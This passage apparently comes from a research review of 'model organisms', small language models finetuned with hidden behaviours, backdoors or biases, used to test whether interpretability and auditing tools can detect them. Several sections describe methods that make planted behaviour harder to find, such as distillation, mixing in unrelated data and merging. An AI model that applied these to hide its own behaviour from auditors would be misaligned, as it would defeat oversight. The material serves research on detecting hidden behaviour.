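Many logit-lens scores fall below the noise floor, so the order of the smallest numbers means little, but the large differences are harder to dismiss. Among the submarine organisms, the one trained on unmixed transcripts scored 20 times as high as the integrated one, although it mentioned submarines slightly less often (75% against 81%). Training on documents produced the most readable cake organisms but almost the least readable Italian-food ones. A researcher who tested the logit lens on only one column or one recipe could have concluded that it works well or that it works poorly, depending on which they chose.

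Integrated DPO had the most consistent effect, with the lowest or second-lowest oracle and steering scores, or very nearly so, for every behaviour on both base models. The oracle's average accuracy was 10.8% on integrated organisms and 41.1% across all trained organisms. Integrated DPO had a high logit-lens score for Italian food, but that score comes from layer 7, where Szablewski and colleagues describe the scores for this behaviour as no better than noise.

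The experiment can't show whether behaviours are harder to find because they were acquired during a model's main training, since integrated DPO also differs from the other recipes in its data and learning rate. At least 97.5% of its data is unrelated to the behaviour, compared with at most 50% for any other recipe, and its learning rate is lower than most. The experiment also covers only one stage of main training, so it doesn't show what would happen if a model picked up a behaviour in pretraining.

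### Students that are harder to read than their teachers

Distillation had the largest effect. Each organism answered prompts on its topic, and a clean model from the other family was then trained on those answers until its expression rate matched the organism's. The table gives the oracle's average accuracy, excluding students trained on prompted models' answers.

| Organisms | Oracle accuracy |
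|---|---|
| All trained organisms | 41.1% |
| All students | 16.3% |
| Students of transcript-trained teachers | 28.9% |
| Students of document-trained teachers | 21.7% |
| Students of post-hoc DPO teachers | 6.0% |
| Students of integrated DPO teachers | 4.8% |

The students scored lower on average for every behaviour and base model, by between 5 and 55 percentage points. The lowest averages are about as low as the worst of the oracle's noise readings, so the oracle may have found nothing in many of these students. Steering and the two lenses showed similar trends on the smaller set of students they were tested on.

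Szablewski and colleagues suggest that post-hoc organisms are easy to interpret partly because their training data are written in an unnatural style. A student model learns the behaviour only from its teacher's ordinary answers, so it doesn't pick up that style.

Dilution could also explain the result, because the researchers kept answers in which the teacher behaved normally. An Italian-food teacher favours Italian food in only about one answer in eight, so its student trained mostly on ordinary answers about food. The transcripts used for the post-hoc organisms, by contrast, all show the behaviour. Training one set of students on all of a teacher's answers and another only on those that show the behaviour would help separate the two explanations.

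Distillation doesn't always make a behaviour hard to find. Some teachers were ordinary models following a written instruction to show the behaviour, and the oracle did particularly well on their students. But these teachers also showed the behaviour on up to 12.5% of unrelated prompts, and some of their students were easy to detect without any tool, so the comparison isn't fair.

Benchmark builders can get difficult test cases with little compute by distilling from a post-hoc DPO organism. Post-hoc finetuning took about half an hour on one A100 GPU, while an integrated DPO run took about four hours on four H100s.

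### Data, base model and data order

The source of the training data matters even when the recipe has the same name. The original submarine dataset combined prompts from existing datasets with preferred answers that a language model had rewritten to mention submarines. A language model wrote all of the second dataset. Organisms trained on the second dataset were generally harder to interpret, and the recipes ranked differently.

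This is some evidence against the idea that unnatural data make an organism easy to read, because entirely synthetic conversations should be at least as unnatural as rewritten ones. But differences in training confound the comparison. To reach the same expression rate, the unmixed transcript organism needed 2,688 examples from the second dataset but 1,040 from the first, and the researchers used a learning rate 2.5 times as high.

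When the base model was changed from OLMo to Gemma, the ranking of the recipes stayed similar for Italian food, changed quite a lot for cakes, and fell somewhere in between for submarines. These changes are mainly a failure of robustness, not of generalisation, because the two models are about the same size.

Data order mattered much less. Szablewski and colleagues trained all seven OLMo cake organisms with three data orders, and almost every set of three had similar scores. This makes it unlikely that the differences between recipes are just luck. However, cakes were the hardest of the three behaviours to read, and scores near zero have little room to vary. The researchers say they lacked the resources to repeat the test on the other two behaviours. A replication with the submarine organisms would be much more informative because their scores range widely.

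### Access to the original model

Most of the tools' success depended on having an earlier checkpoint to compare with. For the submarine organism trained on unmixed transcripts, the logit lens assigned 68.7% of its probability to relevant words when applied to the activation difference in the last layer, but about 0.001% when applied to the organism's own activations in that layer.

The activation oracle's scores on the Italian-food organisms varied greatly across training recipes when it was used with a reference model, but were roughly constant without one. The recipe therefore affected this tool's scores mostly by changing the difference between the organism and the reference model. A researcher who used the oracle without a reference would have concluded that the recipe hardly mattered.

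The choice of reference model can matter too. In their main results, Szablewski and colleagues compared every organism with a checkpoint from before the DPO stage. They also tried a "sibling" model that had gone through ordinary DPO without the target behaviour. Oracle and steering results were often similar with either reference, but logit-lens results diverged widely.

Results also varied by layer. The logit lens usually worked best near the end of the network, while steering worked best in the middle layers for the Italian food organisms and in later layers for the submarine organisms. The main results use the best layer for each organism, which favors the tools because an auditor wouldn't know in advance which layer to trust.

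### Does mixing in unrelated data hide the behaviour?

Minder and colleagues found that mixing a small amount of unrelated text into the training data weakened the traces on every model they tried. Szablewski and colleagues mixed in much more, one unrelated example for every relevant one, and found no consistent effect. In eight comparisons between mixed and unmixed OLMo organisms, mixing substantially lowered the oracle's accuracy in two, raised it in two and left it about the same in four. Among the students, mixing lowered accuracy by 17.4 points on average when the teacher was trained on transcripts and raised it by 9.8 points when the teacher was trained on documents.

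One possible reason is that the two groups held different things constant. Minder and colleagues kept the same 40,000 false-fact documents and added other text, which weakened the organisms' belief in the false facts. On Llama-3.2-1B, the traces vanished with the smallest amount of added text, but the belief score fell too. Some of the apparent benefit of mixing may therefore come from the organisms learning the behaviour less well. Szablewski and colleagues removed this effect by matching how often their organisms expressed the behaviour.

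The drop in belief scores can't fully explain the weaker traces, because the scores fell considerably less on Qwen and Gemma than on Llama, yet the traces still weakened. Minder and colleagues also retrained their bad-advice organisms with ordinary chat data mixed in. This weakened the traces but hardly changed the misalignment, so mixing seems to have made the behaviour in those organisms harder to find. An investigator with access to the differences still did better than one that could only chat.

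The amount of training may matter more. Both groups used synthetic documents to teach Gemma 3 1B false facts about cakes. Minder and colleagues normally used 40,000 documents, whereas the other study trained its unmixed organism on 224, or 14 updates of 16 documents each. Minder and colleagues found that training on fewer documents also weakens the traces. If the traces come from overfitting, organisms trained so briefly may have had little overfitting for the unrelated data to prevent.

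That could explain why mixing often had no effect, but not why it sometimes made an organism *easier* to read. The matching procedure may be responsible for those cases. For the Italian-food DPO organisms on OLMo, the mixed version saw 256 examples, while the unmixed one saw 2,560 at a tenth of the learning rate and in batches eight times as large, so the difference between their scores can't be attributed to mixing alone. The unrelated data were also less varied than intended, because about 36% of the dataset used in the DPO and transcript recipes were duplicates.

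The closest comparison with Minder and colleagues' work is the OLMo organism taught the cake facts with documents, since both groups mixed such documents with text from the same web dataset. Its logit-lens score was 2.4% without mixing and 2.1% with it, a difference within the margin of error. This suggests that mixing has little effect on the score when the strength of the behaviour is held constant, but the evidence is one pair of organisms trained far less than Minder and colleagues' were.

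To settle the question, researchers could train organisms on 40,000 documents with and without unrelated text, then compare checkpoints at which they believe the false facts equally strongly. If the mixed organisms were still harder to read, the advice to mix would hold even after accounting for strength of belief. Until then, researchers can expect mixing to weaken the traces of heavy training on repetitive documents, but a mixed organism may not be a harder test than an unmixed one.

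### What a tool's score says about the mechanism

The results from the 61 organisms are strong evidence against judging a tool on a single recipe, at least for models of this size. Models with a billion parameters are probably too small for sophisticated deception, and they have no reason to hide a fondness for submarines. Larger models with harmful behaviours could show either more or less variation between recipes.

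Matching the expression rate also makes organisms alike in only one aspect of their behaviour. Two organisms that each mention submarines in 75% of military answers could differ in whether they do so in passing or at length, and that might affect what a tool finds. Szablewski and colleagues also can't say how much the rate itself affects a tool's score, because they didn't train any behaviour at several different rates. Behaviours with higher rates were generally easier to read, but they differ in many other ways too.

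The evidence is weaker still for claims about mechanisms. A large gap between two organisms' scores doesn't show that they produce the behaviour differently. Both might use the same few attention heads to bring up submarines, while one also carries a constant trace of its training data that the tools pick up. The overfitting test by Minder and colleagues makes this plausible. It showed that the readable direction helps an organism predict its training documents, but it did not show that the behaviour depends on that direction.

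To find out, researchers could ablate the difference vector in organisms built with several recipes and measure the expression rate again. If the rate stayed the same, the tools would have been detecting a side effect. Researchers would also need to check whether the ablation or the original finetuning had damaged the model, a possibility that a reanalysis of these organisms has since examined.

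## Do the differences come from damage done in training?

Finetuning can damage a model in ways unrelated to the target behaviour. The model may lose general knowledge, follow instructions less well or start reciting its training data. If some recipes do more damage than others, that might explain why the same tool does well on one organism and badly on another. Damage could help a tool, since an organism that recites its training documents is easy to detect, or hinder it, since a less fluent organism may provide less information.

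Several popular sets of organisms show signs of damage, but damage is clearly linked to tool scores for only one tool, the logit lens. Even then, the training recipe could have caused both.

### Signs of damage in published organisms

In June 2026, Arcadia Alignment's *Your Model Organisms Might Be Fried* reported the first results from two or three weeks' work on this question. The team tested AuditBench organisms, emergently misaligned organisms, and models from Open Character Training, which gives a model a personality such as "poetic" or "loving". They compared each with the model it came from.

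Most organisms did nearly as well as before on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, but clearly worse on IFEval, which tests whether a model follows precise instructions. They also became worse at predicting ordinary web text. Almost all of them scored lower on "preference coherence", which measures from 0 to 1 how consistently a model prefers some outcomes to others. No organism stayed close to its original model on every test.

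The team also read some of the outputs. Qwen3-14B normally reasons inside "thinking" blocks before it answers. One AuditBench organism, a Qwen3-14B model trained to defer to users, used these blocks correctly only 56% of the time, down from 100%. Sometimes it began a block with junk such as the Chinese word for "law enforcement". When the researchers forced it to open a block properly, it still seemed able to reason.

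Other organisms repeated material from the synthetic documents they were trained on, which described PRISM-4 and its fictional maker, Nexus. When asked "What inspired the author to write this book?", the flattery organism answered that PRISM-4's communication patterns had inspired the author. Across the Qwen organisms trained on synthetic documents, 15.2% of 18,584 completions mentioned PRISM-4 or Nexus, although no prompt told the models they were PRISM-4.

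In a sample of 300 leaks, 41% had no connection to the prompt, and about half of those also described the organism's hidden behaviour as if it were a documented fact. Leaks that did both make up roughly 3% of all completions, so an auditor who read a hundred completions could expect to see the hidden behaviour described about three times, without any interpretability tool.

### Objections to the note

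An AuditBench author replied to Arcadia Alignment that the developers had deliberately trained the Qwen organisms without reasoning, using a new chat format with no thinking blocks, which probably explains why the blocks broke. AuditBench's core results came from its Llama organisms, not the Qwen ones. Another commenter had seen similar training badly damage Qwen3-32B, but said the results varied between runs and the model was sometimes completely normal.

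This reply deals well with the broken reasoning but not with the leaks, which have no obvious connection to thinking blocks. Independent researchers reported in the same thread that they had found leaks in many public organisms outside AuditBench, including backdoored ones. Their method generates many completions and ranks them by how much more likely each is under the organism than under a trusted reference model. Completions that reveal the planted behaviour often appear in the top ten or hundred. The researchers warned that a future deceptive model would not leak like this, so testing an auditing tool on organisms that do could make it look better than it is.

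Another reader disputed most of the benchmark evidence, arguing that poor prediction of web text is weak evidence of damage in a model that has been through chat training. The drops on MMLU were very small except in organisms with personalities such as "poetic" or "humorous", which nobody would expect to answer exam questions plainly. Lower instruction-following scores are also to be expected, because an organism trained to do something unusual will sometimes do that instead of what the user asked. The reader accepted that the loss of preference coherence might be real, and that such conspicuous behaviour makes these organisms poor stress tests for auditing.

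An organism may score low on a benchmark only because it is doing what its developers trained it to do, so it is fair to object to calling the organisms "fried". The benchmarks can't distinguish this trained behavior from accidental damage. But a low score can still matter when the behavior is intended, because the behavior may affect what an interpretability tool finds.

Training also doesn't have to do much damage. *Training Natural Schemers* (2026) ran the same kinds of test after each stage of its training. Synthetic documents and supervised finetuning lowered preference coherence, and reinforcement learning lowered it only a little further. The total drop in coherence was much smaller than the one Arcadia found, and capabilities stayed almost intact.

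The source of the training text may be part of the reason. In *Shared SFT Lessons Across Alignment, Model Organisms, and Toy Models* (2026), researchers finetuned Qwen3.5-4B on responses rewritten by either GPT-4.1 or Qwen itself. The GPT-4.1 versions lowered the model's score on a test of difficult science questions more, but they also instilled the intended trait more strongly. Researchers who want a strong trait therefore have a reason to choose the more damaging data.

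### How to check an organism for damage

Wang and colleagues argue that researchers should judge an organism on whether it shows the target behaviour when it should, keeps the original model's capabilities, and produces natural-looking outputs. They measure the target behaviour by how often it appears with and without the trigger. They measure capabilities with MMLU and with MT-Bench, in which a judge model rates answers to 80 chat questions.

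They measure naturalness in two ways. For written reasoning, a judge model studies labelled solutions to maths problems by the organism and the original model, then guesses which of the two wrote a new solution. If the judge is right a fraction $d$ of the time, the score is

$$\min\big(2(1-d),\,1\big)$$

The score is 1 when the judge does no better than guessing, which is right half the time, and 0 when the judge is always right. For activations, they repeat Minder and colleagues' test with the average activation difference on unrelated text. Here the score is the share of decoded words that have nothing to do with the finetuning.

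They divide the capability scores by the original model's and cap them at 1, so on every scale 1 means "no worse than the original". Szablewski and colleagues had done a simpler check, running a coherence grader on a subset of outputs, and every model passed except one distilled student. MT-Bench is more sensitive. The cake organism trained on mixed transcripts passed the coherence check, but Wang and colleagues found that it scored 3.85 out of 10 on MT-Bench, compared with 5.34 for the original OLMo.

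### Retraining 80 organisms with less damage

Pando is a set of small Gemma models that another group trained to follow hidden rules. In the version used here, the model reads a description of a car and answers "yes" or "no" to buying it, according to a decision tree with one to four levels. Wang and colleagues took 80 of these organisms made with supervised finetuning and trained a new version of each with DPO. Each new version had to follow its rule at least 95% of the time.

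The table gives average scores as a percentage of the original Gemma's. It also includes six Pando organisms whose developers had mixed in unrelated data.

| Organisms | Number | MMLU | MT-Bench | Naturalness of reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised finetuning | 80 | 97% | 86% | 47% |
| Retrained with DPO | 80 | 98% | 94% | 88% |
| Supervised, with chat data | 3 | 97% | 79% | 3% |
| Supervised, with web text | 3 | 98% | 63% | 5% |

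MMLU hardly distinguishes the four groups, so a developer who checked only that would have missed most of the damage.

They then tested whether tools work better on less damaged organisms. Among the original 80 organisms, MMLU score correlated positively with how accurately each language-model investigator recovered the organism's rule. This was true even for an investigator that had no interpretability tool and never interacted with the organism. It was given only ten cars with the organism's correct yes-or-no answers, so damage to the organism couldn't have affected the investigator's accuracy.

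Differences in how complex the rules were explained the correlations. Some four-level trees depend on several features of the car, while some three-level trees reduce to "yes if the car is used". Simple rules are easier to guess, and training a model to follow them also does less damage. The correlations disappeared once Wang and colleagues controlled for how well a single feature could predict the answers.

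A comparison of the two versions of each organism avoids most of this problem, because both follow the same rule. For organism $i$, let $\Delta A_i$ be the change in a tool's accuracy after retraining and $\Delta V_{ik}$ the change in the $k$-th of the four capability and naturalness scores. They fitted

$$\Delta A_i = \alpha_{d(i)} + \sum_{k=1}^{4}\beta_k\,\Delta V_{ik} + \varepsilon_i$$

where $\alpha_{d(i)}$ is a separate constant for each depth of tree. For the logit lens, the four changes explained 25% of the variance beyond what depth explained (p = 0.0002). The lens improved most on organisms whose MMLU and MT-Bench scores had recovered most. For the investigator with no tool, the figure was 1%, as it should be.

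In one organism, the decisive feature was usually the brand. On cars that the organism rejected for being BMWs, "BMW" appeared among the lens's top ten words 13 times before retraining and 64 times after. Four times out of five, the investigator proposed a rule about price alone before retraining and a rule that included the brand afterward.

The result doesn't extend to most of the other tools. Of the nine methods tested, two of them baselines, only the logit lens and a circuit-tracing tool showed a significant relationship after correction for multiple tests. Leaving out a single organism could make the circuit-tracing result non-significant. No single score was significantly related to any tool's accuracy. Even for the logit lens, the improvement could be due to some other effect of DPO, because retraining changed the training objective as well as the amount of damage.

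### Damage and the 19 OLMo organisms

Wang and colleagues also reanalysed 19 of the OLMo organisms with cake, Italian-food and submarine behaviours. They reran the activation oracle and the logit lens, both on the organism's own activations and on the difference from an earlier model. They subtracted each behaviour's average before computing rank correlations, so that easy behaviours wouldn't distort the result.

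| Tool | Applied to | Correlation with MMLU | Correlation with MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logit lens | Organism's own activations | +0.76 | +0.61 |
| Logit lens | Activation difference | +0.16 | +0.01 |
| Activation oracle | Organism's own activations | −0.31 | −0.20 |
| Activation oracle | Activation difference | −0.08 | −0.09 |

Only the first row is statistically significant. The +0.76 is large, but with only 19 organisms its 95% interval is wide (0.39 to 0.92).

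The second and fourth rows matter more for the recipe effects that Szablewski and colleagues found, because their main scores came from activation differences. Capability barely predicts scores on activation differences. The ranking of the submarine organisms also changes with how the lens is applied. The one trained on unmixed transcripts had by far the highest score on activation differences, but on its own activations it scored less than a fifth as much as the integrated DPO organism. The kind of damage that MMLU and MT-Bench detect is therefore unlikely to explain most of the differences between recipes.

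The strong correlation in the first row may come from the training recipe. Nine of the organisms were trained with DPO and ten with supervised finetuning. After the same adjustment for behaviour, a randomly chosen DPO organism scored higher than a randomly chosen supervised one 90% of the time on MMLU and 96% on the logit lens. Wang and colleagues say the difference between the two training methods accounts for most of the correlation. DPO might preserve capabilities better and, separately, make the trained behaviour easier to read with the logit lens.

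The scores are also tiny. In the best submarine organism, relevant words received less than 0.09% of the lens's probability, even though "rail" and "defenders" were counted as relevant. Running the same lens on the original OLMo, which already mentions submarines fairly often, would help. If the original scored as high as the DPO organisms, the lens would be picking up what they had kept from it, not what they had learned.

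### Biased medical models

For a more realistic test, Wang and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B to answer multiple-choice medical questions with one of three biases: diagnosing rheumatoid arthritis in women, choosing aggressive treatment for young patients, or choosing low doses for Asian patients. They trained only the final choice of answer, so any written reasoning came from the original model's habits. Of 603 candidates with different recipes, settings and seeds, 163 showed their bias often enough with the trigger and rarely enough without it.

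Supervised finetuning again did more damage than DPO, with the supervised organisms losing 10 to 17 percentage points more of the original model's accuracy on medical questions. DPO implicitly penalizes moving away from the original model, but adding an explicit penalty of that kind to supervised finetuning barely helped. DPO had problems too, as many runs either failed to learn the bias or collapsed into repeating one word without an extra term that directly raises the probability of the preferred answer.

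To see whether training damage affected what a tool could detect, they measured what share of the words the Jacobian lens produced were relevant to the bias. The table shows how that share correlates with three measures of capability.

| Bias | Organisms | MMLU | MT-Bench | Medical accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Race | 61 | +0.32 | +0.29 | +0.49 |
| Gender | 59 | +0.11 | −0.40 | +0.01 |
| Age | 43 | −0.27 | −0.49 | −0.33 |

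Wang and colleagues highlight the figures of +0.49 for race and −0.40 for gender, which use different measures of capability. The sign also changes within the MT-Bench column, where more capable organisms revealed more about a racial bias and less about a gender or age bias. If damage simply made models harder to read, all three rows would be positive.

Even these correlations are hard to interpret, for three reasons. First, the gender organisms kept nearly all their chat ability (every recipe averaged at least 99% of the original model's MT-Bench score), so the −0.40 correlation is based on very small differences. Second, the organisms only had to pass a threshold for showing the bias and were not matched on how often they showed it. Stronger training could have made a bias more visible and also lowered capability, which would produce a negative correlation. Third, 58 of the 163 organisms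 are weakened copies of other trained models, so they are not independent data points and the p-values are probably too small.

The link to successful auditing is weaker still. An investigator agent tried to identify each bias, either by chatting alone or with one of three interpretability tools. Of the 60 correlations between its scores and the organisms' capability and naturalness, only one was significant after correction. How often an organism mentioned the bias in its reasoning predicted much better whether the agent would find it by chatting alone (correlation 0.79). Much of that correlation probably comes from differences between the biases, since organisms mentioned race in 79% of their biased answers and age in only 9%.

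### Merging back towards the original model

The weakened copies come from a method that Wang and colleagues recommend for repairing damage. They average the weights of the finished organism with those of the original model:

$$W = (1-q)\,W_{\text{base}} + q\,W_{\text{target}}$$

With $q=1$ this is the organism and with $q=0$ the original model. LoRA makes it especially easy. The organism's weights are $W_{\text{base}} + BA$, so substituting them into the formula gives

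$$W = W_{\text{base}} + q\,BA$$

Merging therefore weakens the adapter without further training. This is useful if capabilities recover faster than the target behaviour fades. In one age-biased organism, the bias was as frequent at $q=0.8$ as at $q=1$, and became too rare only at 0.6 or below. Medical accuracy rose from 82% to 97% of the original model's as $q$ fell, but the paper doesn't report whether it reached 97% while the bias was still frequent enough.

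Merging had a small benefit on average. The combined score for capability and naturalness rose from 0.958 to 0.970 for age, and by 0.005 or less for the other two biases. The score is also biased towards merging, because it increases with similarity to the original model and merging makes an organism more similar by construction. A higher score therefore isn't independent evidence that the organism resembles a model that picked up its bias in ordinary training.

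Merging may not make an organism a harder test for model diffing either. A smaller adapter should shrink the activation difference but leave its direction roughly the same, so a tool that rescales the difference may work just as well.

### The case against mixing in chat data

Minder and colleagues advised developers to mix in unrelated data to hide the traces of finetuning. Wang and colleagues advise against adding chat data unless there is a specific need for it. In all six comparisons on the medical organisms, mixing made the written reasoning easier to tell from the original model's, lowering the naturalness score by 0.03 to 0.16.

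The organisms had picked up the style of the chat data. With one dataset, they wrote 11.1% of their maths solutions as bullet-point lists, compared with 1.5% for the original Llama. With another, their solutions became terse. Training on chat data alone, with no medical questions, had a similar effect, so the bias didn't cause the change in style. These organisms' activation differences also contained almost no readable traces before mixing, so there was nothing for mixing to fix.

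The advice is less convincing as a general rule. Other organisms do have readable traces to hide, and chat data sometimes protected the medical organisms' competence. In the gender organisms trained with supervised finetuning, chat data raised medical accuracy from 79% to 96% of the original model's. Developers have to decide whether natural-looking reasoning or medical knowledge matters more for the tool they are testing. Mixing in answers written by the original model might preserve both, since those answers would not teach it a new style.

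### Finding out whether damage is the cause

All the links between damage and tool scores are correlations, as Wang and colleagues acknowledge. Even in the strongest evidence, from the retrained Pando organisms, damage accounts for only about a quarter of the variance in the logit lens's improvement. The rest is due to tree depth, noise and other causes.

Researchers could test directly whether damage causes the differences by damaging organisms on purpose. They could train copies of one finished organism on unrelated text until their MT-Bench scores fell by different amounts, and keep only the copies that still showed the target behaviour at the original rate. If a tool's score changed with the amount of damage, damage would be a plausible cause. They would need to repeat this with several kinds of unrelated text, because each kind might leave its own traces.

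Until someone does this, capability and naturalness scores are useful mainly for spotting organisms that are obviously broken. Wang and colleagues and Arcadia Alignment both warn against using these scores as targets. A developer who tuned an organism until it passed every check could end up with a model that does well on MT-Bench but still implements its behaviour in a way that no ordinary training would produce.

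## Does the random seed change the mechanism?

Two organisms can come from the same recipe, show the target behaviour equally often and still differ internally because their training runs used different random seeds. A claim about a mechanism isn't robust if it holds for only one seed. When researchers retrain ordinary language models from scratch with a new seed, the models usually develop similar abilities but use different attention heads for them. Organisms finetuned from the same base model may differ less, but few studies have compared their internals. In at least one backdoor experiment, the seed determined whether the organism learned the intended rule.

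### Where the randomness comes in

Pretraining starts from random weights and goes through the data in a random order. Finetuning has its own data order and, with LoRA, a random starting value for the matrix $A$. Evaluation adds randomness because an organism samples its answers and researchers choose which prompts to use.

These sources differ enormously in how much compute they take to study. Sampling more answers takes very little. Repeating a finetuning run is feasible for small organisms. Szablewski and colleagues needed half an hour of GPU time for each of their one-billion-parameter organisms, so ten seeds would take about five hours. Almost no one has the compute to repeat the pretraining of a modern chat model. Researchers can instead use existing models pretrained with several seeds, but the public ones are small.

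A single seed often sets both the data order and the adapter's starting values, so a paper that reports "three seeds" may have varied both. To find out which matters, researchers would have to fix one and vary the other. Szablewski and colleagues varied the data order and found little effect on tool scores, though only for the cake behaviour.

### What would count as the same mechanism?

*Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research* (Trott, 2025) proposes five "axes of correspondence" along which mechanisms in two models might match. The hypothetical examples below concern two organisms trained on risky financial advice with different seeds.

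| Axis | What matches | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Functional | What the components do | Replacing the output of a few attention heads cuts misaligned answers by a similar amount in both |
| Developmental | When they appear in training | The heads begin to affect the answers after about 200 steps in both |
| Positional | Where they are | The heads are about halfway through the network in both |
| Relational | How they connect to other components | The heads take their input from an earlier head that detects questions about money in both |
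| Configurational | Their geometry in weights or activations | The two misalignment directions have a cosine close to 1 |

Trott treats a match on the functional axis as the minimum. Two mechanisms that match on that axis can still differ on all the others, so researchers who claim that a mechanism "replicates" should specify the axis on which it does.

In a companion post, *Generalizability in LLM-ology, revisited* (2025), Trott imagines a researcher who finds two heads that track noun phrases in layer 4 of a small model. Heads within a layer are numbered arbitrarily, so there is no reason to expect the same two heads to track noun phrases after the model is retrained from scratch. Organisms finetuned from the same base model inherit its heads and its activation space, so their head numbers correspond.

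### Retraining ordinary language models

*PolyPythias* (van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues, 2025) is the largest public test of pretraining seeds for this type of model. It added 45 training runs to the Pythia models, with nine new seeds at each of five sizes from 14 million to 410 million parameters, bringing the total to ten seeds per size. Each seed changed both the initial weights and the data order, so the results can't separate their effects.

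Training was mostly stable across seeds. Models of the same size reached similar accuracy and learned at similar points in training, and probes for seven kinds of linguistic information, such as parts of speech, did about equally well. But on two multiple-choice tests, agreement between seeds on individual questions was only about 0.5, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. The probe results don't rule out different mechanisms, because they show only that the same information is available in each model, not how each model stores it.

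Two of the 50 runs were outliers, with sudden jumps in training loss and poor final accuracy. Both were among the ten runs at 410 million parameters, so a researcher training one model of that size would have had a one-in-five chance of getting an outlier. The weight statistics of these two runs diverged from those of the others well before their accuracy fell.

Trott used the same suite to study "1-back" heads, which attend to the immediately preceding token. In nine seeds at each of four model sizes, these heads emerged after roughly 1,000 training steps. Their development over training had an average correlation of 0.99 between seeds of the same size. In the 14-million-parameter model, they tended to form in layer 3 with some seeds and layer 4 with others, so the mechanism was more consistent on the developmental axis than on the positional one. Trott didn't test the functional axis, which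 would have required intervening on the heads.

Bali, Stanley and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying LLM Attention-Head Stability*, compared heads more generally. They trained GPT-style models in 26 configurations, with 50 seeds for each configuration of two, four or eight layers and five seeds for each 12-layer one. For each head $h$ in a reference run $m$, they looked for the most similar head $j$ in the same layer of every other run $n$:

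$$S_h=\frac{1}{N-1}\sum_{n\neq m}\;\max_{j}\;\operatorname{mean}_{p}\,\cos\!\big(A^{m}_{h}(p),\,A^{n}_{j}(p)\big)$$

Here $A(p)$ is the pattern of attention between the tokens of prompt $p$, and $N$ is the number of runs. A score of 1 means that every other run has a head with the same pattern.

In an eight-layer model, the average score fell from 1.0 in the first layer to about 0.70 in the fifth. Other deep configurations had a similar dip near the middle, and longer prompts made it worse. Part of the dip may come from the matching method. Bali and colleagues also found that heads in early and late layers resemble their neighbours, which makes a good match easier to find there than in the middle layers, where heads are more distinctive.

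Weight decay, which shrinks the weights slightly at every step, made heads more stable. When Bali and colleagues replaced Adam with AdamW, which has a better form of weight decay, stability scores rose clearly in the 8- and 12-layer models that had feed-forward layers, with almost no change in how well the models predicted text. A training choice can therefore affect whether a mechanism replicates even if it barely affects performance.

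The residual stream was more stable than the attention heads that write to it. This is encouraging for tools that read the residual stream, which include most of those used on organisms. However, Bali and colleagues measured its stability with centred kernel alignment, which compares how two models arrange a set of inputs relative to each other. Because it ignores rotations, a high score doesn't mean that a direction found in one model will work in another without first being mapped into that model's activation space.

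Tigges, Hanna and colleagues (2024) had already found, in *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale*, that the parts of a mechanism can change while its overall design stays the same. They studied circuits, the small sets of connected components that perform a task. In one task, the model had to complete "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". Some attention heads copy the right name to the end of the sentence, and others stop them from copying the wrong one. In a 160-million-parameter Pythia model, one copying head acquired its role after 4 billion tokens of training and lost it at 30 billion, but the model kept doing the task in the same way with other heads. The study compared stages of training and model sizes, not seeds, so its result only suggests what a change of seed might do.

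These studies are most relevant to whether a finding would hold in another base model. If Haseeb and Tahir's five heads depend on how Qwen's pretraining happened to go, another base model might use different heads for the same job. The studies provide much less evidence about what happens when someone finetunes the same Qwen model twice.

### Finetuning the same model again

A natural way to compare two finetuning runs is to compare their adapters, but with LoRA this can be badly misleading. Let $G$ be the gradient of the loss with respect to the original weight matrix. $B$ starts at zero, so the first step of plain gradient descent with learning rate $\eta$ gives

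$$B=-\eta\,GA^{\top},\qquad \Delta W = BA=-\eta\,G\,A^{\top}A$$

The seed determines which $r$ of the $d$ input directions $A$ spans, and the factor $A^{\top}A$ keeps only the part of $G$ that lies along them. Different seeds give different directions, so the expected cosine between the two updates is only about $r/d$. With rank 16 and 4,096 inputs, that is 0.004, even though both runs are learning the same thing from the same gradient.

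Longer training can change this figure, and measured values vary widely. *Scaling Parameter-Efficient Fine-Tuning for Brain Encoding* (2026), which trained adapters to predict brain scans, found an average cosine of 0.026 across 15 seeds. Yet the adapters changed the model's predictions in nearly the same way, with a correlation of 0.934 between seeds. In *LoRA Superposition across Pretrained Models* (2026), adapters for the same model and task had a mean absolute cosine of 0.424, perhaps because $A$ moved further from its starting point in those runs. In the simplified model in *Backbone-Specific LoRA Geometry* (2026), some similarity should remain because every run starts by descending the same gradient.

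Differences in weights between seeds are therefore a poor noise floor. *The Effect of Tissue Detection on False Positives of Diffusion-Based Artifact Detection* (2026) compared adapters for tissue images. Changing the training data but keeping the seed gave relative differences of 0.21 to 0.39 between adapters, while changing only the seed gave 1.08 to 1.10. Using the seed differences as a noise floor would wrongly suggest that the data hardly matter. Researchers should compare organisms by their activations and behaviour instead.

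Few studies have done that with several seeds of one organism. *Finding "misaligned persona" features in open-weight models* (2025) used sparse autoencoders to find features that become more active in emergently misaligned Llama and Qwen models, based on one finetuning run per model. In a small, quick follow-up, one of the researchers finetuned each model with three seeds and listed the 200 features that changed most in each run.

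| | Llama | Qwen |
|---|---|---|
| Features in the top 200 for all three seeds | 145 | 158 |
| The 10 features linked to misalignment: in the top 200 for all three seeds | 10 | 5 |
| The same 10 features: in the top 200 for at least two seeds | 10 | 9 |

This is far more overlap than chance would produce. The Llama autoencoder has about 131,000 features, according to Neuronpedia's *Llama3.1-8B-IT (Instruct)* page, so three random lists of 200 would share about $200\times(200/131{,}000)^2\approx 0.0005$ features. A stricter baseline would be organisms finetuned on *good* advice, since some features may change under any finetuning. The cut-off at 200 exaggerates the instability, since between 93% and 100% of the top 100 features in one run were in the top 200 of another.

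The Qwen column still matters for claims about particular features. Although the list as a whole was stable, half of the features that the researchers had singled out as relevant to misalignment were missing from it in at least one run.

Seeds made a much larger difference in *Weird generalization and inductive backdoors*. Its organism learned to act like a particular US president when the prompt contained a string of digits with that president's number in a fixed position. For example, "57201609" triggers the 16th president, Abraham Lincoln. The researchers left some presidents out of the training data to test whether the organism had learned the rule. With some seeds, accuracy on the missing presidents jumped from chance to perfect during the second pass through the data, but with others the organism failed to learn the rule.

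The training loss showed no matching jump, so we could not have used it to tell when an organism learned the rule. The failed runs may have memorised each string separately, which would produce the same behaviour on the training triggers through a different mechanism. Comparing the internals of successful and failed runs would be an unusually clean test of whether a tool can distinguish two such mechanisms.

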